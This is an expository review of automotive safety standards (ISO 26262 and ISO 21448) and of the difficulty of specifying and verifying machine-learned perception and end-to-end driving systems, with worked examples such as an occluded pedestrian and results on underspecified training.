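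If the insufficiency is in the specification of the whole vehicle, there is no third step, and the triggering condition leads directly to hazardous behaviour. ISO treats the lorry and its driver's failure to stop as contributing factors and the hazard as the source of the harm.

Engineers can break the chain in several places. If the car brakes only when a camera confirms the radar's detection, the radar's weakness becomes a *multiple-point* insufficiency, which is dangerous only in combination with a weakness in the camera. Missing a pedestrian in one camera frame rarely causes trouble, but missing the same pedestrian in many consecutive frames may cause a collision.

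The chain also includes drivers who use a system in ways the manufacturer did not intend. *Direct misuse* can be a triggering condition, as when a driver switches on a motorway function in a city and the car misses a stop sign. *Indirect misuse* makes an existing hazard harder to control. ISO's example is a driver who falls asleep although the system requires constant supervision. If the car also has a camera to detect inattention, an accident requires two insufficiencies, each with its own triggering condition. One makes the car steer wrongly, and the other makes the camera miss the inattentive driver.

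How analysts label a link in a causal chain depends on where they begin. Van der Ploeg and colleagues describe a driver who means to switch on hands-off steering but presses the button next to it. The display gives no feedback, and the driver lets go of the wheel. Pressing the wrong button is the triggering condition, the missing feedback is the insufficiency, and together they cause confusion about which mode the car is in. In an analysis of the car's drift into the next lane, that confusion is itself a triggering condition.

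### Shrinking the hazardous areas

ISO sorts all the scenarios that a vehicle might meet into four areas, according to whether engineers know about them and whether they are hazardous:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | The car passes under a gantry on a flat road | Engineers know that the radar mistakes gantries for vehicles near hilltops |
| Unknown | A harmless situation that nobody has considered | The radar makes the same mistake under some other structure, and nobody has noticed |

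Engineers estimate the risk of the known hazardous scenarios and change the system if the risk is too high. ISO's headings for these measures include system modification, functional restrictions and handing over authority. In the gantry case, the manufacturer could fit a radar that measures height, limit how hard the car brakes at motorway speeds or leave the decision to the driver. Engineers then test sensing, planning and actuation separately before testing the integrated system.

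Engineers cannot write test cases for scenarios they don't know about, so they have to search for these scenarios with long drives on public roads, test tracks and simulation. If a test car brakes under a railway bridge, the team can add that scenario to the known hazardous ones and work on it. A fix can also create new unknown hazards. Software that ignores stationary objects above a certain height will no longer brake for gantries, but it may also ignore a high trailer standing across the road.

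The areas illustrate the work, but no one can measure them. According to van der Ploeg and colleagues, engineers aim to reduce the *probability* that hazardous scenarios lead to dangerous behaviour. A thousand unknown scenarios that almost never occur may matter less than one that occurs every week.

### Acceptance criteria and validation targets

Some hazardous scenarios always remain, so a manufacturer has to decide how much risk is tolerable. It states this limit in an *acceptance criterion*, which may be a number or a comparison. ISO mentions deriving a reasonable accident rate per kilometre from traffic statistics. For a lane-keeping system, engineers could instead compare an unwanted tug at the steering with a gust of side wind, which drivers are known to handle.

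A *validation target* is the test result that supports the claim that a system meets the criterion, such as an endurance run of a set number of hours without hazardous behaviour. Suppose, for illustration, that a manufacturer accepts one injury per 100 million kilometres from unnecessary braking, and that one in a hundred unnecessary braking incidents leads to an injury. The cars may then brake unnecessarily at most once per million kilometres. In dense traffic, more of these incidents would end in a collision and the target would need to be stricter, which is why ISO makes targets depend on the market and the operating conditions. How far the cars must drive to demonstrate such a rate is a separate statistical problem.

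In *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026) at the chipmaker Qualcomm list four principles behind such criteria. A developer may require that a new system be at least as good as the existing one, that its benefits outweigh its new risks, or that its risk be as low as reasonably practicable. The fourth principle, minimal endogenous mortality, uses a natural death rate as the yardstick. They write that these principles keep the risk no higher than that of a competent human driver or the system already in use. That goes too far, because a risk reduced as far as is reasonably practicable can still be higher than a human driver's.

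Turning a limit for the whole vehicle into limits for its components is harder still. For Level 3 and above, where the system drives without constant supervision, ISO suggests breaking down a numerical criterion in this way, but *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* finds the standard vague on how to do it. Researchers are still working on methods, and a 2025 IEEE conference paper by Armin Reisgys, Steffen Joos and Sebastian Fricke addresses this problem.

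### The pedestrian behind the parked cars

*What's Really Different with AI?* (Nolte, Salem and colleagues, 2025) gives a worked example that shows how the analysis can extend to a learned component. An automated car is on a straight city street with one lane in each direction and vehicles parked along the side. A pedestrian is about to step out from between two of them. The example is hypothetical, although several of the authors work for vehicle manufacturers and suppliers.

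The analysis begins with what people need from the car, which is that it obeys the traffic code and poses less risk than human drivers in comparable conditions. The hazard is injury to vulnerable road users, and the safety goal is to prevent collisions with them. The hazardous behaviour is following the lane too fast to brake in time.

Suppose the car reacts in half a second and brakes at 7 m/s². From 50 km/h, it needs about 21 metres to stop. If the pedestrian steps out 10 metres ahead, the car can avoid hitting her only if it is travelling at about 32 km/h or less. Above that speed, it is going too fast to stop in time even if every sensor works perfectly, because it needed to slow down before she came into view.

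Nolte and colleagues trace the car's functional insufficiency, its inability to predict what hidden pedestrians will do, to a gap in the specification. The specification listed pedestrians and parked vehicles but not areas hidden from view that might contain a pedestrian. The triggering condition is the presence of someone in such an area.

To close the gap, they add hidden areas to the software's description of the world. They also extend a required skill, "responding to vulnerable road users", to hidden road users. If a learned component handles perception, the new requirement also applies to its training data, which "must contain labeled occluded areas". An engineer can then check the dataset for what the specification had missed.

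The example supports their view that much of the difficulty comes from the open world and not from machine learning, since handwritten software with the same omission would drive just as fast. A network can learn from the labels to mark places where someone might be hidden, but somebody still has to decide how much the car should slow down for a gap that is nearly always empty.

The analysis also succeeded because the analysts already had hidden pedestrians in mind. *Risk Management Core* (2023) criticises the standard on this point because it contains general guidelines for finding performance insufficiencies but refers to no method for finding insufficiencies of specification. The criticism is a little too strong, since the standard's bibliography includes the handbook for System-Theoretic Process Analysis, in which analysts model the controllers in a system, ask when each command would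 be unsafe and derive constraints from the answers. Those questions can expose missing requirements, but they still depend on analysts who know the traffic well enough to recognise an unsafe command.

### Components with no safety rating

The two standards can also lead to different conclusions about which components need attention. Abbaspour and colleagues warn that when a functional safety analysis requires only ordinary quality management for a component, developers often take this as proof that the component cannot cause harm.

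Their example is a Level 2 system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways while they keep watching the road. Learned perception software helps determine whether the car is on a suitable road. In the example, the car is on a similar road right beside a motorway, but the software places it on the motorway. The system offers hands-off driving, the driver accepts, and the car follows a wrongly calculated path out of its lane and into another vehicle.

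For functional safety, the team rated this unintended activation S2 for severity, E2 for exposure and C2 for controllability. These ratings add up to 6, one below the threshold for the lowest integrity level. The team also noted that the driver is responsible for activating the system only where it is safe. Their SOTIF analysis gave the same severity and controllability ratings. However, ISO 21448 requires an assessment of the remaining risk whenever both of these ratings are above zero, so the hazard cannot be dismissed at this stage because the situation is rare.

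The case shows that the ratings can diverge, but not how often they do or how dangerous the function is. The team assumed for the example that the remaining risk exceeded the acceptance criterion. They argue more persuasively that when the car itself offers hands-off driving, many drivers will take the offer as a sign that the road is suitable.

As a proof of concept, they then wrote requirements for the perception software. One allows at most one false classification of the road in ten hours, which at 100 km/h is one per 1,000 kilometres. Their example of an acceptance criterion is one undesired event per million kilometres. The two figures are consistent only if at most one false classification in a thousand leads to such an event, and they give no evidence of this.

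### Where the manufacturer's intent comes back

ISO 21448 removes design intent from the definition of a hazard but keeps it in other definitions. "Intended functionality" means specified functionality, and misuse is use in a way that the manufacturer or service provider did not intend. The *operational design domain* is the set of conditions in which a driving system is designed to function, and ISO adds that "designed" means "specified". A manufacturer that specifies a narrower domain can therefore reclassify some accidents as misuse rather than insufficiency.

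This is less of a loophole than in ISO 26262, because ISO 21448 covers reasonably foreseeable misuse. A manufacturer that expects drivers to use a motorway system in town has to address that use even if the manual forbids it, but its own analysts judge what is foreseeable.

Behaviour that a manufacturer wants is harder to catch. Tesla's rolling stops might pass an assessment under ISO 21448 if the acceptance criterion covers only collisions. Koopman and Widen consider a hypothetical study which finds that rolling through stop signs prevents rear-end collisions and improves safety overall. They think people would still regard the risk as unreasonable, because the car would be breaking traffic law automatically.

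Whether to allow rolling stops and how fast to pass parked cars are questions of *driving policy*, which ISO defines as the "strategy and rules defining acceptable actions at the vehicle level". The term appears in the standard's vocabulary but not in the headings of its main clauses, which deal with planning algorithms, sensors and actuators. Any further guidance in the annexes is informative, so manufacturers do not have to follow it. An engineer can use the standard to find that a car passes parked vehicles too fast, but needs other sources to determine how fast it should go.

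Some researchers want to build those sources into the process. Jannis Erz, Simon Burton and Eric Sax contributed *Extending the Automotive Safety Life Cycle Towards Operational Safety of Automated Driving* to the same IEEE volume. Erz's later dissertation, *Agiler Lebenszyklusprozess für die modellbasierte Gewährleistung der Betriebssicherheit hochautomatisierter Fahrfunktionen* (2026), adds an operational concept and legal and regulatory requirements to the life cycle. He says these additions close structural gaps in current safety standards, and he applies them to a Level 4 motorway pilot, which drives without human backup within its domain.

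### Safety as a set of constraints

Koopman and Widen propose a more thorough change. In their definitions, a system is acceptable if it meets all its *safety constraints*, which are limits that come from the requirements of everyone with a stake in the system:

| | ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 | Proposed definitions |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a bad outcome | Physical injury or damage to persons | Any loss, including damage to property and the environment and negative effects on society |
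| What risk combines | Probability and severity of harm | Probability of a loss or pattern of losses, and how much it matters to stakeholders |
| What makes a system acceptable | No unreasonable risk | A safety case showing that the system meets every constraint |

A limit on total risk would usually be one of the constraints. Others might require a car to leave the traffic lanes when a fire engine approaches with its siren on, or forbid certain patterns of harm. Koopman and Widen imagine automated cars that halve road deaths but double pedestrian deaths. A constraint on pedestrian deaths would rule these cars out despite the lower total. Koopman and Widen also don't limit the safety case to a defined environment, as is usual, because a driverless car has to cope when a sudden downpour takes it outside its operational design domain.

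These definitions would cover rolling stops and robotaxis that block emergency crews, regardless of what the manufacturer intended. But somebody would have to decide who counts as a stakeholder and what to do when stakeholders' demands conflict. The constraints would also be another written list, and engineers can overlook a constraint as easily as a requirement. Koopman and Widen acknowledge that some requirements, such as those from future court rulings, will be unknown in advance, and they call their proposal the start of a discussion.

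### Unknown hazards at release

They object mainly that ISO 21448 presumes developers can make specifications complete enough before release. That assumption may be wrong if the hazards have a *heavy tail*, meaning that much of the risk comes from a very large number of situations, each extremely rare.

Two hypothetical cars each behave dangerously once per million kilometres. The first has ten hazardous scenarios, and each occurs once per 10 million kilometres. In 100 million kilometres of testing, engineers will meet each about ten times and can fix them all. The second has 10,000 hazardous scenarios, and each occurs once per 10 billion kilometres. The same testing will reveal about 100 of them, and fixing those will leave about 99% of the risk.

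A defender of the standard can reply that ISO does not require a complete specification. An acceptance criterion limits the risk, not the number of unknown scenarios. If one dangerous event per million kilometres were acceptable, the second car could go on sale with nearly all its hazards undiscovered, as long as the manufacturer could demonstrate that rate. Engineers following the standard also revise the specification as they learn more. In the 2022 edition, ISO added a clause under which manufacturers monitor cars after release and evaluate and resolve the problems they find.

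Koopman and Widen agree that the standard allows for such improvement but note that it still presumes an acceptable level of risk on the first day. They prefer UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous vehicles, because it treats the expected level of safety at release as uncertain and requires manufacturers to track it with safety performance indicators. The reply answers the charge that ISO 21448 demands completeness, but it makes the case for release depend on statistical evidence about hazards nobody has identified.

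Field monitoring cannot replace that evidence, because the public is exposed to the remaining hazards before monitoring can reveal them. Monitoring also depends on what the cars record, and a car that never detects a cyclist may have no record of nearly hitting her. Nolte and colleagues argue that evidence of an underestimated risk must lead to a new assessment and an update, and in severe cases to taking the whole fleet off the road until the manufacturer has fixed the problem.

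ISO is revising the standard. The revision began on 14 October 2025, according to *Road vehicles*, a project page from the German standards institute DIN. ISO's project entry, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*, shows that the committee began studying a working draft on 3 July 2026. This is an early stage, with more drafts and votes to come. The scope in that entry repeats the 2022 text almost word for word and includes the same two kinds of insufficiency.

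## Whether training data can stand in for a specification

Engineers who find a gap in a specification can fill it. Nolte and colleagues, for example, started from a list of objects and added a missing entry for areas that might hide a pedestrian. The component that has to recognise the pedestrian once she is visible usually has no such list. Its developers have a large set of labelled images instead, and how much of functional safety they can still use depends on whether those images can serve as a specification.

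### Why nobody can define a pedestrian for a camera

Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, suspect that there is no specification for recognising a pedestrian and that tasks of this kind may be "inherently unspecifiable". Cars encounter categories that people made, and there is psychological evidence that rules only partly capture such categories. People also need examples to learn them.

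One could define a pedestrian as "an object with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, standing upright". Salay and Czarnecki point out that this definition excludes someone in a wheelchair, someone with one arm and someone whose head is behind a signpost. A program also can't use the definition until someone defines "leg" and "torso" in terms of pixels, which is no easier than defining "pedestrian".

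Engineers can write partial specifications even for an "unspecifiable" task, by stating constraints that every output must meet. But ISO 26262 expects a complete statement of a component's safety requirements, and nobody has one for this task. In his slides *RE for AI* (2021), Daniel Berry, a requirements engineer at the University of Waterloo, reports that AI specialists shrug when he asks them how to write a specification that would settle whether a learned system does its task correctly. The conference paper *From Failure to Alignment* (2026) still starts from the lack of a systematic process for working out requirements for learned systems.

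### Where the chain of requirements breaks

In 2012, soon after ISO 26262 first appeared, Spanfelner, Richter and colleagues argued in *Challenges in applying the ISO 26262 for driver assistance systems* against treating samples as a specification. Their argument predates most of the learned components now on the road. They worked for the testing company TÜV SÜD and the car supplier Bosch.

On the left arm of the V, engineers need some knowledge or assumption about the world to turn a safety goal into a technical requirement. The paper calls this a *deductive model*. For an airbag, the goal "open in an accident" becomes a technical requirement once engineers assume that an accident produces a certain acceleration in a certain direction. That assumption is too simple. In a case that reached Germany's Federal Court of Justice in 2009, a pothole caused the same acceleration, and the airbag went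 off and led to an accident.

The airbag's engineers knew their whole assumption, that a certain acceleration means a crash, before they built anything. They could ask what else produces such an acceleration, estimate how often it happens and set the threshold accordingly. Engineers working with a camera have no comparable assumption that leads from "pedestrian" to pixels. They have samples, perhaps thousands of hours of recorded driving with a classification for each scene, and they adjust the parameters of a general-purpose function until it fits them. Spanfelner and colleagues call the resulting model *underspecified*. Training creates the link between the goal and the software's behaviour, after the requirements should have been finished.

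Tests on the right arm of the V model have little to check, because the safety goal about pedestrians never became a requirement that a tester could test the network against. A module test can show that each artificial neuron computes correctly and that the programmers implemented the learning algorithm properly, but a network trained to recognise handwriting could pass the same test.

A good fit to the samples is also weak evidence that a model is correct outside the sampled range. The paper illustrates this with a straight line fitted to points from a sine curve. Between 0 and 0.5, the line *y* = *x* stays within about 0.02 of the curve, but at *x* = 3 the line gives 3 and the true value is 0.14. More samples between 0 and 0.5 would not reveal this larger error.

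Spanfelner and colleagues consider such weaknesses unavoidable, even with future sensors and computers. Their claim concerns completeness and has little bearing on error rates, which better networks have since greatly reduced.

### What a list of examples leaves open

If the training set were the specification, then in the notation used earlier, *S*(*x*) would contain only the label for each image in the set, and both "pedestrian" and "no pedestrian" for every other image. A program that stored the training images with their labels and answered "no pedestrian" to everything else would meet this specification.

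Salay and Czarnecki argue that a specification is valuable because it covers cases nobody has listed, possibly infinitely many. The braking rule fits on one line and covers every combination of gap and closing speed. Labelled images can't provide that coverage. Even a picture of 10 by 10 pixels, each black or white, has 2¹⁰⁰ versions, and a billion labels would cover about one in 10²¹ of them. This comparison overstates the problem somewhat, since nearly all those pictures are meaningless speckle. Real street scenes are a small and orderly part of the possible images, which is why networks can learn from samples at all. But the training set does not explicitly specify the order found in real scenes.

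Training cannot count as verification either, because a network fitted to its labels is "correct by construction", and its agreement with them is evidence only about the training program. Developers do hold back some labelled images for testing, which gives independent evidence, but only about average performance on images like the ones they collected. If one image in 10,000 shows a wheelchair user at dusk, a network that misses every one of them loses only 0.01 percentage points of accuracy. Dangerous situations tend to be similarly rare, and street scenes also change over the years, making the collected images less representative.

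Testers of ordinary software also try only finitely many cases, but this can be enough because they know the rule the software follows. The emergency brake software divides one number by another and compares the result with 1.5, so if it behaves properly at gaps of 42 and 60 metres, a tester has good reason to expect the same at 50. With a network, success on two images is much weaker evidence of success on a third. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) likewise hold in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* that testing alone is insufficient.

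### How many of the standard's methods survive

Salay and Czarnecki measured what the missing specification costs. They went through the verification and testing methods in the software part of ISO 26262 and asked whether each still applies if a component has no specification. They asked again for a component that has a specification but whose inner workings nobody can interpret. For each integrity level *a*, they then calculated

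*score*(*a*) = Σ *C*(*m*) · *R*(*m*, *a*) / Σ *R*(*m*, *a*)

where both sums run over the methods *m* of one type. *C*(*m*) is 1 if the method still applies and 0 if it doesn't. *R*(*m*, *a*) is 2 if ISO highly recommends the method at that level and 1 if ISO recommends it. Methods without a recommendation add nothing.

ISO's four methods for handling errors in a software architecture show how the arithmetic works, although they belong to neither type. Suppose that some condition made parallel redundancy impossible and left the other three alone:

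| Method | ASIL A | ASIL B | ASIL C | ASIL D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static recovery | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Graceful degradation | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Independent parallel redundancy | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Error-correcting codes | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total weight | 3 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| Score without redundancy | 3/3 = 1.00 | 3/3 = 1.00 | 4/5 = 0.80 | 4/6 = 0.67 |

The average over the four levels is 0.87. Without this method, the score stays the same at levels A and B and falls by a third at D.

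For the real methods, the averages came out as follows, and they barely varied between levels:

| Condition | Verification | Testing |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, but people can interpret the component | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| A specification, but people cannot interpret the component | 0.26 | 0.97 |

Without a specification, about half of the verification methods and about half of the testing methods are lost. Some verification methods still work because a person who can read a pedestrian classifier may spot bad logic just from knowing what pedestrians are. If nobody can read the component, inspections and walkthroughs are lost too, leaving about a quarter of the verification methods. This hardly affects testing, since most tests use only inputs and outputs.

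A neural network that recognises pedestrians typically lacks a specification and is not interpretable, and the table has no row for that combination. Any method that works when both problems are present must also work when only one is, so the score for such a network can be at most 0.26 for verification and 0.52 for testing.

These figures measure how much of the standard still applies, not how much safety is lost. The weights reflect how strongly ISO recommends a method, and a highly recommended method may find few faults. *C*(*m*) is a yes-or-no judgement by two researchers, whereas the 2017 paper by Salay and colleagues had a third category for methods that engineers could adapt, such as walkthroughs. The scores also cover only the 2011 edition of the standard and learned components within a human-designed architecture, which excludes end-to-end driving.

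A method can also be applicable to a neural network but of little help. In fault injection, for instance, testers can cut connections or change parameters at random. This shows how damage affects the network, but not whether the undamaged network recognises a wheelchair user.

### What the methods are meant to achieve

Counting methods leaves out their purpose. Hawkins, Habli and Kelly, in *The Principles of Software Safety Assurance*, distilled from existing standards and practice what they call the "immutable core" of any software safety justification. Engineers know the result as the "4+1" principles, because the last one governs how thoroughly to pursue the other four. Set against a learned component, the principles run into trouble at different points:

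| Principle | Programmed braking rule | Learned pedestrian detector |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Define requirements that address the software's contribution to hazards | "No braking request unless the time to collision is below 1.5 seconds" | "Recognise pedestrians" names the task but gives no test for who is one |
| 2. Preserve the intent of the requirements at every level of refinement | A reviewer notices 15 seconds where the level above has 1.5 | There are no levels between "recognise pedestrians" and millions of parameters |
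| 3. Satisfy the requirements | Tests on either side of the threshold | An average error rate on sample images |
| 4. Identify and mitigate hazardous behaviour of the software | Engineers read the design and code for unwanted effects | Engineers can only probe the network from outside |
| +1. Match the confidence in all this to the risk | A higher ASIL brings more reviews and more thorough tests | Much of the extra work checks the general-purpose network and not what it learned |

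The second principle is weakened most, while the first and third are strained but still hold. Salay and colleagues note that engineers can still state "identify pedestrians" as a high-level requirement and trace it to a hazard. Engineers can also write requirements for the data and check the data against them. But there are no documents between the high-level requirement and the data requirements, so a reviewer can't compare one document with the next as they normally would.

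The last principle matters more than it may seem, because ISO 26262 relies on rigour for software. If the extra rigour at ASIL D goes into code that nobody doubted, the level no longer indicates how trustworthy the component is.

### Equal test scores, different behaviour

Principle 4 is especially hard to meet because training can introduce behaviour that depends on chance. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) studied this effect in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training pipeline (the data, the type of model and the training procedure) *underspecified* if it can return many models that do about equally well on test data from the same source as the training data. This is a problem when those models behave differently on other data.

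They begin with an example that needs no neural network. A textbook epidemic model has two unknowns, the transmission rate *β* and the number of days *D* that a person stays infectious. Early in an outbreak, infections grow exponentially at the rate *β* − 1/*D*, so early data determine only that difference. To take illustrative values, *β* = 0.3 with *D* = 10 and *β* = 0.7 with *D* = 2 both give a rate of 0.2 per day. Both versions have cases doubling every three and a half days and fit the first weeks equally well, but the first predicts a peak with 30% of the population infected at once, and the second a peak below 5%. A program that fits the early data will return one or the other depending on where its search starts.

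For image recognition, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard network, on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 categories. The copies differed only in the random seed, the number that determines the chance elements of training. The researchers then tested all 50 on ordinary photographs, on photographs that a program had severely degraded, and on ObjectNet, a set of pictures showing familiar objects in unusual settings. They repeated the tests with 30 versions of BiT, a larger network that had already learned from a much bigger image collection. The table gives the average accuracy and, after the ±, the standard deviation between copies:

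| Test images | ResNet-50 (50 copies) | BiT (30 versions) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 75.9% ± 0.1 | 86.2% ± 0.1 |
| Pixelated | 19.7% ± 2.4 | 55.5% ± 0.8 |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% ± 0.8 | 46.2% ± 1.9 |
| Motion blur | 10.0% ± 0.7 | 51.5% ± 0.8 |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% ± 0.3 | 72.3% ± 0.2 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% ± 0.2 | 52.0% ± 0.5 |

If the scores follow a bell curve, the best and worst of the 50 copies would be about half a point apart on ordinary photographs and about 11 points apart on pixelated ones. Scores on ordinary photographs did not reliably predict scores on degraded ones, so a developer could not have picked out the more robust copies in advance. Two copies of ResNet-50 gave different answers for 16% of ordinary photographs, although their accuracy was practically the same.

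The spread is largest where ResNet-50 gets four out of five images wrong, and no engineer would let a car depend on a network that inaccurate. For altered brightness, where it still works tolerably, the standard deviation is only about three times that for ordinary photographs. BiT is more accurate on every test, and its versions disagree on only 6% of ordinary photographs, but its spread for altered contrast is more than double that of ResNet-50. Scale raised average accuracy without eliminating chance variation between versions. None of the test images are traffic scenes, so these figures can't be applied to a car.

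In a test closer to real use, the researchers trained ten versions of a network to detect diabetic eye disease, varying only the random starting values. Accuracy differed more between the versions on images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test set. Chance in sampling would rarely produce such a difference (*p* = 0.007), even with only 287 images from the new camera.

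Underspecification differs from the better-known problem of misleading data. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin cancer network that relied on the ink marks surgeons draw around suspicious spots. Ink was correlated with cancer in the training data, so any retrained copy would probably rely on it too, and engineers who had found the problem once would know what to fix. When behaviour is underspecified, the data do not determine which behaviour the network learns, so a retrained copy may behave differently. Evidence about one trained network therefore doesn't automatically hold for its successor. Salay and colleagues had warned in 2017 that retraining on the same data can give a different result and make earlier safety assessments hard to reuse.

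The remedy in the 2020 paper is to test explicitly for every important behaviour that ordinary test data do not guarantee. A tester might change the camera or the lighting and check that the model's output stays the same. These tests require somebody to write down which behaviours matter, which means writing a specification again.

### From writing the specification to checking the result

The semantic gap between intentions and specification has causes that go beyond data. Burton, Habli and colleagues (2019), in *Mind the Gaps*, a group that includes engineers, a philosopher and a lawyer, name three:

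- **The surroundings are complex and unpredictable.** City streets hold many kinds of road users, and the mix changes as new vehicles appear and people adapt to automated cars.
- **The system itself is complex and unpredictable.** It combines several kinds of sensor, each with its own weaknesses, and its algorithms have to guess what other people are about to do.
- **People hand over decisions to the system.** Without a driver to fall back on, the specification has to say what the car should do in every situation, including those with no fully safe option left.

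When developers collect examples of the behaviour they want instead of writing a specification, the work of deriving the specification becomes the work of demonstrating that the learned behaviour meets the intent. Burton and colleagues call this a "no free lunch" effect. They imagine a network that gives an 83% probability of a pedestrian in one video frame, then 26% for a pedestrian and 67% for a road sign in the next. The two frames look identical to a human viewer, and no written rule explains the change.

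Replacing a specification with training data makes the safety engineer's job harder. A specification splits the safety check into two smaller ones. Engineers test, largely with tools, whether the behaviour *b*(*x*) lies in *S*(*x*), the actions the specification allows. Experts debate a readable document to decide whether *S*(*x*) lies within *N*(*x*), the acceptable actions. Without *S*, engineers have to compare behaviour with human needs directly, one situation at a time.

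Manufacturers can reduce the problem, as the same paper describes, by restricting cars to mapped districts, limiting learned components to narrow tasks or adding independent sensors that cross-check one another. These measures make the car less useful or more expensive.

### The trained model as a specification

Some software engineers, including Christian Kästner of Carnegie Mellon University, author of *Machine Learning in Production* (2025), regard a trained model as closer to a specification than to an implementation. On this view, training resembles requirements engineering, because a training program derives rules from data much as an analyst derives them from interviews with users. The implementation is the code that carries out the model's arithmetic, and that code is usually correct. El-Soufi and Fleischmann (2020) teach students in *SE4AI Requirements and Risks* that if the implementation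 is correct and the result is still wrong, the model may be the wrong one.

Asking whether such a model is "correct" then makes little sense, because there is nothing else to compare it with. It is more useful to ask whether the model fits its purpose. For this reason, the lecture notes *Quality Assurance* classify model evaluation as validation, not verification.

If the model is the specification, then *S*(*x*) contains exactly one action, *b*(*x*), and the first of the two checks passes automatically. This explains why so many checks on a neural network succeed but give an assessor little information. Treating the model as the specification also discourages developers from calling each wrong answer a bug in the code. A wrong answer is more like a bad requirement, which ISO 21448 already treats as an insufficiency of specification.

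Specifications are worth having because people can read them and object. A network is complete as a specification, since it fixes an output for every possible input, but people can't read it. When Tesla listed seven conditions for rolling through a stop sign, the regulator could see what the company had decided and dispute it before anyone was hurt. A network that had learned the same behaviour from recorded drivers would also contain the rule, but it would be spread over millions of parameters, and somebody would have to notice the behaviour before anyone could dispute it.

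### How much of the difficulty comes from the open world

Nolte and colleagues present the strongest challenge to this argument. They accept most of the facts but think that researchers and standards committees blame too much on AI. They criticize a 2024 slide by Philip Koopman with the line "Machine Learning breaks the Vee". Koopman argues that rigorous engineering gives good grounds to believe a system is safe before the final tests begin, and the tests then confirm or refute that belief.

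How confident engineers can be after a successful test campaign depends heavily on how confident they were before it. Suppose that safe software always passes the campaign and unsafe software passes one time in ten. Engineers who were 99% confident that the software was safe will be 99.9% confident after a pass, while those who started at 50% will be only 91% confident.

Nolte and colleagues agree that good grounds are hard to find for automated cars, but they attribute much of this to the open world. Developers cannot foresee every situation a car will encounter, and no one has settled how to turn a safety target for the whole vehicle into pass or fail criteria for its parts. Both problems would remain even if all the software were written by hand. The problems that Nolte and colleagues consider specific to AI are the opacity of the models, their sensitivity to small changes in the input,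 and questions about datasets, such as whether the labels and the mix of examples are adequate.

Much of the evidence suggests that incomplete specifications are not unique to machine learning. Two of the three causes of the semantic gap, the system's surroundings and the transfer of decisions to it, have nothing to do with learning. Even Spanfelner and colleagues, whose paper began the debate, put parameters that engineers tune by hand in the same category as machine learning, because in both cases people complete the model from samples during development. A pedestrian detector built from hand-written rules about edges and proportions, with thresholds adjusted until it worked on recorded video, would also lack a complete specification, and it would probably recognise fewer pedestrians than a learned one.

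The lack of a specification therefore comes mostly from the task. Learning removes the record of the decisions that led to a solution. Somebody chose each rule in the hand-written detector, so an assessor can ask why it requires two legs and discover that nobody thought of wheelchairs. If a network overlooks wheelchair users, there is no such decision to question, and the assessor finds out only by testing with wheelchairs. The difference is one of degree, since a large enough program full of tuned thresholds can be nearly as hard to follow. Salay and Czarnecki's scores suggest that the difference still matters, because verification drops to about a quarter without interpretability even where a specification exists.

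Learned systems also differ from programmed ones in how changes can be checked. If programmers exempt overhead gantries from a braking rule, a reviewer can read the new condition and work out which situations it affects, including a high trailer that it might wrongly exempt. If a team adds labelled images of hidden areas to a training set and retrains the network, every parameter may change, so the team has to check whether the network still recognises the pedestrians it recognised before.

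## What determines learned driving behaviour when no rules are written

Other software uses a pedestrian detector's output to decide how to drive. A network trained to drive makes those decisions itself, including ones that engineers used to write rules for, such as when to brake, how much room to give a cyclist and whether to stop at a stop sign. Machine-learning researchers call such a network a *policy*, a function that maps each situation to an action. It differs from ISO's "driving policy" because it produces actions without stating rules about which ones are acceptable.

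Developers influence a learned policy's driving behaviour indirectly. They choose which drivers the network imitates, which formula measures its mistakes, which outcomes to reward, whose preferences to use when refining it, and which test to use when selecting the version they release. ISO 26262 defines malfunction relative to design intent, and for a learned policy these choices may be the only record of that intent.

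### From modules to a single network

The usual design for an automated car is a chain of modules. Perception software turns sensor data into a model of the surroundings, planning software chooses a path, and control software steers and brakes. *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues, 2026) explains that programmers fix the interfaces between modules, so engineers can check each module against its own specification and replace one without checking the whole car again. Even if perception is a neural network, an engineer can require it to locate every pedestrian within 50 metres of the car to the nearest half metre (illustrative figures). Engineers still face the problem of defining a pedestrian, but the planning software has a specified accuracy to rely on.

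Ullrich and colleagues also see limits to this method. They compare two roads with the same free space ahead of the car. One is a motorway with a queue of traffic in the next lane, and the other is a road by a school where classes have just finished, a school bus is waiting and children may cross between parked vehicles. A perception module that outputs "lane free" is right both times, but the car should slow down near the school. In better software, perception, prediction and planning influence one another, so the loop as a whole can behave badly even when every message is within its permitted range.

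In *end-to-end driving*, one trained system maps sensor data to a path or to control commands. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, survey research up to June 2026 and find that few modern systems are a single opaque block. Many still build an internal map of lanes, objects or occupied space, but training shapes that map to serve the final plan. Some of these structures exist only during training. Others remain visible while the car drives, so a tester can check whether a pedestrian appears on the map. This check is weaker than in a modular car, because a correct map does not guarantee a safe action and the planner may have learned to rely on something else. If the system outputs a path, software can check it for collisions before the car follows it, whereas a steering command alone gives little information about where the car will be in three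 seconds.

*Vision-language-action models* add a language model, so that a passenger can give instructions and the car can describe its plans. In *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems*, Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026) analysed the hazards of SimLingo, a research system of this kind. One danger they describe is a car that follows an instruction to reverse without checking who is behind it. To list malfunctions, they first had to write down what SimLingo was supposed to do. One of their five functions is to reject dangerous instructions. Another is to "process information properly" from the camera, but a tester cannot check this without a definition of "properly". The car's commentary cannot supply that definition because, as Guan and colleagues warn, explanations may not match what produced the path. For example, a car that announces "slowing for the cyclist" may be slowing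 for another reason.

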